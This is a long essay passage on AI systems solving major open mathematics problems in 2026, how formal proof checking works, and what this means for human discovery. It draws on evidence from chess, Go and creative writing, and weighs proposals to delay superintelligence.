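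Models that anyone could use were also doing research by then. For the First Proof project, mathematicians supplied ten problems whose solutions they had never posted online. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that expert referees judged that at least one of four AI systems had solved seven of them, with no more than minor revisions needed. Computing costs were tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

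The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down under these equations, for example by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system had proved that such a flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*), or about a century of work in total. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at about $15 million or more. OpenAI said it would not collect the problem's $1 million prize.

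The agents built on an approach pioneered by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were already pursuing it. The two sides disagree about what happened next, but in Aaronson's account, OpenAI heard about the pair's progress and moved in with far greater resources.

Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, had warned on Mastodon five days before the announcement that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances (Tao, 2026). Engineers already simulate fluids well and had little practical need for the answer. The problem was useful to mathematicians mainly because people would have to develop new ideas to solve it.

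### 722 manuscripts in a day

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

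One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old son told her that she "got cooked". Moshkovitz found the manuscript so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and she called the strange new code it relied on "alien craziness". But she also thought mathematics might become "heavenly" for people with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out.

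The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson mocked this by imagining the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of unexplained formulas. The joke is fair in that nobody owns an open problem. But Ramanujan worked with Hardy in Cambridge for years, whereas mathematicians could not question OpenAI's model because the company had not made it available.

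### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number *x* had a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498, a difference of 129. The hypothesis implies that this difference never gets much larger than the square root of the number you count up to, which here is 1,000.

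In August 2026, after Claude made progress on a related problem, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann Hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It covers both the hypothesis and a generalized version about primes in sequences, such as those ending in 7. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people had ever written in Lean, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge did not publish a version in English because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

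A program can check such a proof because every step follows a fixed rule. In a simplified example, suppose one line is "every even number has property P" and the next is "12 is even." A third line may then be "12 has property P." The program only has to compare the third line with the other two. This check doesn't depend on what P means or why it matters, and the program can repeat such comparisons millions of times.

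Something could still go wrong outside the steps themselves. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out four possible problems within a day:

1. **The formal statement might not be the Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had carefully examined.
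2. **The code might not run.** Dozens of people compiled it successfully.
3. **The code might prove something else**, for example by changing a definition. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. **The checker might have a bug.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

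The last problem is real. Aaronson (2026) points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that bugs in Lean have let through proofs that 0 = 1. But several independent checkers are very unlikely to all make the same mistake. People therefore had to read the statement of the theorem and trust the checkers, but they didn't have to read the proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked both versions. He also used three companies' AI systems to draft a 265-page guide for human readers. He describes the guide, which still relies on thirteen unproved hypotheses, as work in progress (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Aaronson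 expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had attempted the same theorem without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

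Even AI companies now struggle to be the first to prove a result. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different. The question is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI released its own proof later the same day.

### What a proof is for

De Toffoli and Duede deny that OpenAI really solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Their paper *After Math* (2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use elsewhere. This resembles Heidari and Mohseni's distinction between verified and understood findings. People used to need the ideas before they could construct a long logical proof, so the two kinds of proof usually came together until AI began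 producing logical proofs without intelligible ones. De Toffoli and Duede call a logical proof alone an answer but not yet a solution, and compare it to the number 42 in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

The comparison is too harsh, because a certified answer can be useful even if nobody understands it. In 1976, the computer scientist Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he had to assume the generalized Riemann hypothesis to prove that the test never fails. Its users no longer need that assumption. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that nobody learns how to prove the next theorem from an answer alone.

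AI can also help to produce proofs that people can understand. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results of 20 November by how well people had digested them. The result ranked first, by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, shows that an idealized fluid without friction can break down with no outside force. They used AI heavily and wrote a proof that people can read. Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger Navier–Stokes result, which also needs no outside force, had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranked last because it existed only as Lean code.

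A written proof can be wrong even if a Lean proof comes with it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof OpenAI published for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one, so Lean had checked a different argument from the one people were trying to understand.

David Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, goes further and treats theorems almost as by-products. He thinks the profession has long rewarded the wrong work. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), he describes one of his best theorems as shockingly easy to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to state. Other mathematicians later built on those definitions, but he made his reputation by using one of them to solve a classical problem.

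If Bessis is right, machines have taken over the part of mathematics that gets the most credit but matters less. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is some evidence against this reassuring view, because the model that produced it invented a new code rather than only applying known definitions. Nobody yet knows whether that code will be as useful to other mathematicians as Bessis's definitions were.

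### From finding proofs to digesting them

Tao's essay on the age of AI divides the work of properly solving a problem into five steps: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb and accept it, and working it into the standard theory that students learn. Tao considers the last step the slowest and most valuable. Mathematicians could once reward the first step alone, because anyone who found a difficult proof usually helped with the others too. AI breaks this connection by producing proofs faster than people can complete the other steps, a problem Tao calls "proof indigestion".

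Better writing by machines might not solve this problem. Tao recalls struggling as a young man through a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain and gradually learning how Bourgain thought. In a human paper, an unusually careful passage often shows where the author had trouble, so the reader knows where to slow down. AI can remove these signs, leaving an argument that is easy to read but hard to learn from.

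If explaining and absorbing proofs is now the scarce work, it should earn more prestige. Tao notes that mathematicians regard refereeing as less prestigious than finding proofs, although it turns individual achievements into shared understanding. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Sanderson proposes giving "motivated explanations" academic credit comparable to that traditionally given for proving open problems. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers also wants to credit those who explain machine results over those who generate them. He imagines future mathematicians as curators who choose from a vast amount of AI-generated mathematics and write books about it.

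These proposals would give mathematicians useful work that depends on understanding. But they would protect people's role only while machines explain proofs badly, and a superintelligence would explain them well.

### Grief and enthusiasm

Many mathematicians were worried about AI before the largest results arrived. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), drafted by sixteen people and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, appeared on 2 June. It warns that AI could flood journals with plausible but wrong arguments, obscure who deserves credit, and let companies steer research towards questions that machines can answer. It calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take full responsibility for correctness, and reserve authorship for people.

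The drafters ask mathematicians to consider whether preserving the field's values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". This is close to the argument for protecting human-led innovation, but it concerns mathematicians' choice of tools. The drafters and the thousands of signatories call for public oversight of AI companies but do not ask anyone to postpone superintelligence.

Gowers attended the workshop that led to the declaration but did not sign it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* reports that he fears "the possible destruction of mathematical culture" and sees no practical way to slow AI down. After the Navier–Stokes announcement he told the Wall Street Journal that he didn't want to say it was all over, "but I certainly don't want to say it's not all over".

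In September, Aaronson wrote more bluntly that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, and that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the world's main provers of theorems. He said he would still prove theorems for enjoyment or to teach people something.

Students have the most to lose. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk that Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company, gave at Berkeley two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He told about 150 students and researchers that the profession they were graduating into "might not even exist". The audience was angry and interrupted him on every slide.

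On the day that article appeared, Avigad called the tone of mathematicians' responses on several blogs "generally positive and encouraging" in *The Future of Mathematics* (2026). People who write for such blogs often have secure careers, which may explain part of the difference. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) is optimistic about what AI can do for the field, but accepts that the future feels "dangerously uncertain" to students and early-career researchers.

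Others find AI useful. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), two of the four 2026 Fields medalists have described how they use it. Tsimerman uses it to speed up routine work and checks the results independently, while Deng has discussed using it to prove lemmas, the smaller results on which a theorem depends. The volunteers who verified the Riemann proof congratulated Alpöge and looked forward to learning the proof's new ideas.

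### Rationing papers and judging people

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules, described in the program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), limit each author to five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI. Recent STOC conferences drew about 800 submissions each, but the public list for 2027 had 1,665 by November.

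Hiring may change too. Lance Fortnow, in *How Will We Judge?* (2026), reports that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three works that a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any earlier ones. They also want committees to test how well candidates understand their work. Heidari and Mohseni propose much the same remedies for science in general. A video is a weak test because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, but unexpected questions in a job interview are harder to prepare for.

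It is too early to tell what has happened to mathematicians' jobs. Mark Braverman of Princeton estimates that American universities have roughly 8,000 research mathematicians, and says that outside critics rarely argue seriously that they cost too much (Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*). The evidence about students is anecdotal so far. For instance, Aaronson no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

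### Which parts machines have taken over

Finding the answer has changed more than the other four parts of discovery. AI is now often better than people at solving problems that somebody has already stated precisely. Sometimes a person guides it, as Alpöge guided Claude for months, but most of OpenAI's October results needed little more than a prompt.

Machines also do much of the checking. About 45% of the October papers came with formal proofs, according to the Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean. For those papers, people only need to check that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and that the checkers are sound. The rest still need careful readers, or an AI that can translate them into Lean.

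People posed the most famous of these problems, and they still have some say in which questions are asked. But they have lost some control over which problems get solved and when. A professor could once leave a problem for a student and expect it to still be unsolved the following year. In October, OpenAI's staff decided for everyone which 4,000 problems their model would attempt.

Braverman argues that machines can't take over the choice entirely, because "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". If proofs become easy to produce, mathematicians can start to value something else, as jewellers would if somebody learned to make gold. This is true, but it leaves mathematicians with less power than they had. Their opinion about what mattered used to determine what people discovered, because only they could prove theorems, and now it determines only what they themselves work on.

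People still have to understand proofs for themselves, and their understanding has fallen far behind what AI has proved. Almost no human understood any of the October proofs when OpenAI released them. AI is helping people catch up, as with Rubinstein's guide. People also still decide which theorems to teach, publish and build on.

### What each side can conclude

People who want to protect human-led innovation can point to how quickly mathematicians lost the chance to be first. Moshkovitz could spend years on a conjecture and see a machine prove it first. But a ban on superintelligence would not have helped her, because weaker AI could already prove it. A ban might still protect the work left to people, particularly choosing questions and explaining results.

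Someone who favours speed can point out that the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years and might have stayed open for decades more. People now know whether it is true, and they have a proof to study if they want to understand why. If they succeed within a few years, AI will have added to human understanding of the subject, even though it took away people's chance to make the discovery themselves.

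Waiting would have done little harm, however. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expected some once people understood the ideas. One reader of his blog, unimpressed by the Riemann proof, asked for better treatments for diseases instead. The mathematical results are therefore the most dramatic successes that supporters of speed can cite, but they save hardly any lives, and saving lives is the strongest argument for speed.

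Laboratory science may change more slowly than mathematics. The Leiden Declaration explains that AI companies like mathematics because computers can check formal proofs without human help, which gives models almost unlimited practice. No program can certify that a drug is safe for children, and testing a drug designed by a model still means waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover. Biologists may therefore keep a decisive role for longer than mathematicians did.

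Artists face a different kind of competition. A program can't verify that a novel is good, and readers don't agree on what would count as success. Discoveries also run out in a way that novels don't. People can still write about a marriage after a machine has written a fine novel about one, so novelists are more likely to lose readers than subjects.

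## Whether people keep creating once machines are better

The displacement argument rests on the assumption that people stop creating, or lose their reason to continue, once a machine does the work better. If they would keep creating alongside a superintelligence, the case for delay is much weaker. Chess and Go players have lived with superior machines longer than almost anyone else, so their experience is the best available evidence.

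### Chess and Go after defeat

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess has become far more popular since. *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that Chess.com grew from 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 to more than 277 million in late 2026. Many of those accounts are probably dormant, but users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day.

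Chess machines did little to cause this boom. It began 23 years after Deep Blue's victory, and Averre attributes it to the pandemic, smartphones and the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit*. But the numbers are good evidence that people don't abandon a game because a machine plays it better. Audiences don't seem to mind either. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion who helps run the international chess federation, told Averre that even casual fans want to know who the best player is. They look to the world championship for the answer, although a good chess program would beat whoever wins it.

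*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) finds that the international community of Go players is also larger than ever, despite an enormous gap between people and machines. No human has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to the program that beat Lee Sedol, reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a human victory, but one series is weak evidence that people have caught up.

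Lee himself said soon after the 2016 match that "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more", but he retired three years later. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes him as navigating an "unemployed" life, although he holds a special professorship at a Korean university. When a machine gets better at Go, people who play to relax or to beat a friend lose nothing, but someone who wants to play better than anyone ever has loses the chance to do so. Ambitious scientists are more like Lee than like the casual players.

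### Whether Go players became more inventive

Players who stayed might still have only copied the machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, the superhuman program KataGo chose its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. If KataGo's move gave a 55% chance and the human's gave 52%, the human's move scored 97 out of 100. The team examined only the first 60 moves of each game, where people seem to learn most from AI.

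The quality of human play in Go changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

To measure novelty, the team looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. If the first nine moves had occurred before and the tenth made the sequence new, the tenth was the novel move. The earlier it came, the more original the game. Novel moves tend to come later as the stock of past games grows, but after 2016 players began leaving known sequences sooner. Their new moves also improved more than their familiar ones. The figures below follow from the team's estimates and show the quality of an average move, in percentage points of winning chance, compared with a familiar move before superhuman AI:

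| Type of move | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AI, a player who departed from known lines of play lost about 0.6 points on average. Afterwards the average loss was only about 0.1 points, so originality had become much less risky.

Shin and colleagues also checked whether players had simply memorized the machine's moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% also improved, as did moves 21 to 50, which players make in positions they have almost certainly never seen. The team then added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the historical record, dated just before the machines' arrival, so that copying one of those sequences would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed. This test is weaker than the others because players may have seen many more AI games on their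 own computers.

Timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that supports it. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Lee Sedol has called the gap between himself and today's best player, Shin Jin-seo, the difference between heaven and earth (장, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, 2026). He also thinks AI has widened the gap between the top players and the rest, because the top players use it better (서울신문, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해*, 2026).

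The creative gain looks smaller when set against a longer record. Beheim analysed 118,348 Go games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves, which largely determine what kind of game follows. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the disruption soon faded, and players still use the main families of openings that people developed in the twentieth century. A much greater burst of new openings came in the early 1930s, when young professionals such as Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru were experimenting without machines.

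The two studies are compatible, because players can begin with two familiar moves and still do something new on the tenth. Together they suggest that AI has taught players very well but has not started a new golden age of human invention. Players have also begun to play more like AI. Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, note that the rate at which people and a program of this kind choose the same move has risen steeply since 2017.

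### Better stories that resemble one another

Researchers ask readers to rate stories because no program can score a story as KataGo scores a Go move. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help.

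Stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by people working alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable they were. The least creative writers gained most, while the most creative gained little. Access to AI ideas also made the stories more alike, raising their average similarity by about a tenth of the whole range found among the unaided stories. Each writer therefore had a reason to accept help that made the collection as a whole less varied.

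Later work has mostly confirmed this. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants in total. AI help raised people's creativity by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which each story passed along a chain of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised it. Readers gave stories from all-AI chains an average of 5.10 out of 7 for creativity, compared with 4.35 for all-human chains. But the human stories were far more varied, scoring 0.53 on a measure of diversity, while the AI stories scored 0.19. From the same prompt, two AI chains each wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter. One human chain wrote happily about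 an AI becoming conscious, and another wrote about scientists who were afraid of that happening.

Li and colleagues then gave people a single role in otherwise automated chains. When people planned the stories, the results became more varied and readers rated them just as highly. When people revised the stories, the results also became more varied, but readers found them less creative. The planning result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that people will keep choosing what to create while machines carry it out.

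But a superintelligence might not need a human planner. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo, which is very old by the standards of late 2026, with members of the public rather than professional writers. Engineers may also be able to make AI writing less repetitive. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) presents a technique that made it 85% to 167% more diverse in meaning. People who want a lasting place in literature therefore can't count on AI writing to stay repetitive.

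### Why a game survives more easily than a search

In *Intelligence as Infrastructure* (2026), the mathematician Lin Lin asks why mathematics should be different from chess and Go, in which machines overtook people years ago. Lin answers that in some sense it isn't, since most mathematicians saw no need to change careers when AlphaGo won. But a game has several protections that a search for something unknown lacks.

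The aim of a game is to win under its rules, and a program that can find a better move doesn't change who won. But a biologist who studies Alzheimer's disease wants to know what causes it, and a machine could supply that answer. Somebody who would refuse the answer must want something besides knowing it, such as the experience of working it out.

Each game of chess also starts afresh, however many games other people and machines have played, but once a person or machine proves a theorem, it is no longer an open problem. Tournament organisers can keep machines out by searching the players and disqualifying cheats, but a university cannot keep its mathematicians from learning of a published proof.

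People also pay to watch other people compete at games, but few funders would pay human scientists for results that a machine could supply more cheaply.

### Choosing unnecessary obstacles

One proposal is to let science become a game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole but agrees not to carry it there by hand. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supply everything anyone could want. A man who likes carpentry can still build a house, although he could have one immediately, and a man who likes research can investigate a question whose answer is already in a computer. Suits thought both men were playing games, and that games were what would make life in utopia worth living.

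Near the end of the book, though, the Grasshopper has a vision in which these people come to feel that a life of games is hardly worth living. They convince themselves that hand-built houses are better and that solved problems need solving again, and eventually they outlaw the computers. An opponent of delay could read this as a satire on people who would ban superintelligence to protect human discovery. But Suits's researchers have to deceive themselves because the answers already exist, whereas people who delay superintelligence would be protecting problems that really are unsolved.

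Nick Bostrom takes up the same question in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He describes a "solved world", where technology is so advanced that nobody needs to make an effort for practical reasons. Even hobbies such as gardening lose part of their point if a machine would produce a better garden. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, which are goals they take on to have something to strive for, such as climbing a mountain on foot.

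Other people can also give someone a purpose that no machine can fulfil. If a man wants a poem by his daughter, only she can write it, and much of what he values is that she wrote it. This applies less to a cure or a proof, which people mostly value regardless of who finds it. Suits and Bostrom give a good answer to anyone who thinks difficult activity is valuable in itself, as in theories of achievement, but they offer less to someone who wants to discover something nobody knows.

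### Whether it is still a discovery

A mathematician might spend three years proving a conjecture after someone has built a superintelligence. If the machine has already published a proof, her work is a rediscovery, like that of a student who works out Pythagoras' theorem alone. She may learn a great deal, but she adds little to what people know. If the machine has a proof but has shown it to nobody, she is the first person to understand why the conjecture is true. If the machine has never worked on the conjecture, she is the first to prove it, even though anybody could have had a proof within the hour by asking the machine.

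The last case is surely a discovery. An amateur astronomer who finds a comet has discovered it, even if an automated telescope would have photographed it the following night. In the same way, the mathematician who finds a proof has discovered it, even if she could have asked a machine. But being able to ask makes her three years of work unnecessary for anyone who only wants the result. She would have to keep choosing to do the work, because whenever the proof wasn't working, she or any of her colleagues could end the search with one question.

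### Keeping some problems for people

AI companies could protect her problem from her colleagues by agreeing not to solve the problems on a published list, or to keep any answers sealed for a period such as 20 years. The AI could still teach her the necessary background and give hints, as a good supervisor does. The list could include questions about prime numbers or distant galaxies and leave out anything that might help a patient.

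A reserved problem is a game in Suits's sense, since people could ask a machine but agree not to. It is an unusually good one because, as long as everyone obeys the rule, nobody knows the answer in advance and the winner adds to human knowledge.

Reserving problems for people works only if everyone obeys. A single company could use up much of a field's reserve in one day, as OpenAI's October release of results on 372 problems suggests. Even an honest company might do so by accident, because a machine that proves a permitted theorem may also settle a reserved one. A ban on superintelligence could be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips but can't easily monitor every question people ask a machine. If everyone did respect the reserve, though, it would be better than a ban for most purposes, because machines could keep looking for cures.

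### AI that defers to people

Another way to protect human originality is to build respect for it into the machines. In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson begins by noting that he never wanted to frame a picture made by AI, because however good it was, he could get a thousand equally good ones by refreshing the page. An AI can always be run again, so it never really commits to one work. A person can make only so many choices in one life, which gives those choices a significance that an AI's choices lack.

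Aaronson suggested teaching AI systems to value creative minds that nobody can copy or restore from a backup. The systems would leave such minds in peace, help them flourish and "let them make the decisions whenever possible". Governments would require this at least until somebody solved alignment in another way. He offered this as a safety idea and said he wasn't sure it would help.

Leaving people to choose among possible works protects discovery better in art than in science. Choosing one song from a thousand possible songs is a creative act, and the choice can change what later listeners want from music. A theorem is true no matter who picks it out. Aaronson similarly argues that somebody else would surely have found relativity without Einstein.

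Something can also be impossible to copy without being original. Ben Standeven, one of Aaronson's readers, objected that the rule would give bacteria the same inherent value as people. Aaronson's wording also requires creativity and intelligence, which should exclude bacteria. It would still cover a dull person as fully as a brilliant one, which is reasonable for a rule meant to keep people safe.

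The larger problem is that people disagree about what they want. A mathematician might ask the AI to keep quiet about a conjecture while an engineer asks it for the proof. Deference to human wishes doesn't determine whose wish comes first. If the AI gives the engineer the proof, the mathematician loses the chance to be the first to find it, even though the AI did as it was told. Deference would help people stay in charge of which questions machines answer, but they would still have to agree to keep some questions for themselves.

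### Learning from an alien

Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer think scientists will have more to do than ever. In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), they imagine an alien landing on Earth that knows everything scientists hope to discover. People would first have to learn to communicate with it. Learning what it knew might then take generations, and people would need to debate the meaning of whatever didn't overlap with their own knowledge. Kempes and Krakauer argue that people who expect scientists to become redundant are thinking only of useful results, whereas science also seeks understanding.

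Part of their evidence comes from activities that people kept doing after machines got better at them. A Bugatti Chiron could cover the distance of a marathon ten times faster than the human record holder, Sebastian Sawe, but this matters as little as horses did to Lederman's Greek runners. The marathon tests how far a human body can go, and only a human can show that. Most of physics is different because its questions are about the universe, so a machine's answer is as good as a person's.

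Their example of mechanical watches is less reassuring. Quartz watches, which appeared in 1969 and kept far better time, devastated the Swiss watch industry. It recovered by making ever more intricate mechanical watches, some with a tourbillon, a device that now serves only to show off the watchmaker's skill. Human science might survive in the same way, as an admired craft, but somebody would have to pay for it, and there might be far fewer scientists.

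Kempes and Krakauer's alien is a better argument. A superintelligence trained on human writing would speak human languages, so scientists would have less translating to do than with the alien, but people would still have to do the learning themselves. Go players have some experience of this. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played move 37, which it calculated a human would choose only once in 10,000 times. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* treats the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had and looks for more such knowledge that people could learn.

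If a superintelligence knew thousands of things like this about cells and stars, scientists could spend their lives studying them. They wouldn't be bored, but that doesn't answer Krenn and Champion's question of what would motivate scientists who had gone from explorers to students.

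## How long a delay would have to last, and whether it would hold

A delay for safety can end once researchers show that a superintelligence would be safe, but people who want to preserve human-led innovation would face the same loss whether superintelligence arrived in 2030 or 2130. They could ask for a fixed number of years, time for institutions to adapt, time to make people more capable, or a permanent ban.

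### A few more decades

ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* proposes measures to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It aims to prevent human extinction and would use the time to build international institutions, but the delay could also give human researchers more time to lead discovery and invention.

If research effort has always grown by 3% a year and continues to, people will do as much research in the next 23 years as in all of history so far. Because ideas get harder to find, this research would raise the level of technology by only about 26% (with *β* at 3 in the growth equation). But the total amount of research would double, which is still a large gain for someone who values discovery as a difficult and competent human activity.

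At today's rate, about 1.4 billion people would die during the 23-year delay, and a safe superintelligence might have saved many of them. The benefit of the delay also depends on people doing the research rather than weaker AI, which already does some of it in mathematics. A fixed term would mostly protect people who are already researchers, because a child who started school this year would finish a doctorate at about the time the term ended.

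### Time for institutions to adapt

*We Should Slow Down*, an August 2026 blog post, supports a slowdown because rapid change would strain already fragile social institutions. Daniel Kokotajlo likewise told Axios that a delay gives society "more time to prepare". Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's plan with him, wants to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

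This kind of delay would naturally end when universities, journals and legislators have new rules for machine-made research. People would still lose the lead in discovery, but would have some say in which parts of discovery they keep.

A decade is a reasonable guess at how long this would take. In a House of Lords debate on 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath offered Britain's rules on embryo research as a model (Hansard, 2026). The philosopher Mary Warnock's committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep embryos alive for only two. The committee began work in 1982 and reported in 1984, and Parliament passed a law in 1990. So one country took eight years to settle a fairly narrow set of questions, even though it started early.

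Many supporters of pacing have something much milder in mind. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Dean Ball, who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, as saying that the slowdown would be temporary and that progress would be "still much faster than even today's rate". Mathematicians are already struggling to adapt to today's rate.

Institutions may also waste the time a delay gives them. The STOC conference changed its rules only after AI had made papers easy to write, although people had predicted this earlier. If AI stopped improving altogether, universities might feel little pressure to prepare for further progress. This is a reason to prefer ten years of slow development to a ten-year halt followed by a rush.

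### Time to make people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a ban to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes using the time a ban provides to raise human intelligence through biotechnology. They hope that much smarter researchers could build a superintelligence safely on the first attempt, without the trial and error that science usually relies on.

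Their reason is safety, but smarter people could also make discoveries that are now beyond anyone, and understand more of what machines find. But this would take a long time. If doctors edited an embryo's genes in 2030, the child would probably not be doing research until the mid-2050s, and many countries forbid such editing. Treatments that worked on adults would be quicker, but nobody has one that raises intelligence very much.

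Even then, enhanced people might not keep the lead for long. A superintelligence would outperform them too, and engineers can improve and copy a machine much faster than a new generation grows up. Enhancement could help people continue to understand science, but it is a poor way to make sure they keep leading it. In the meantime, ordinary scientists might lose their place to enhanced colleagues instead of machines.

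### A permanent ban

Only a permanent ban would prevent AI from displacing people as leaders of discovery and invention, since a temporary one would just postpone it. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* argues that people should be able to discuss not building human-level general AI now "or maybe ever", although it says a pause on all frontier development is infeasible for now.

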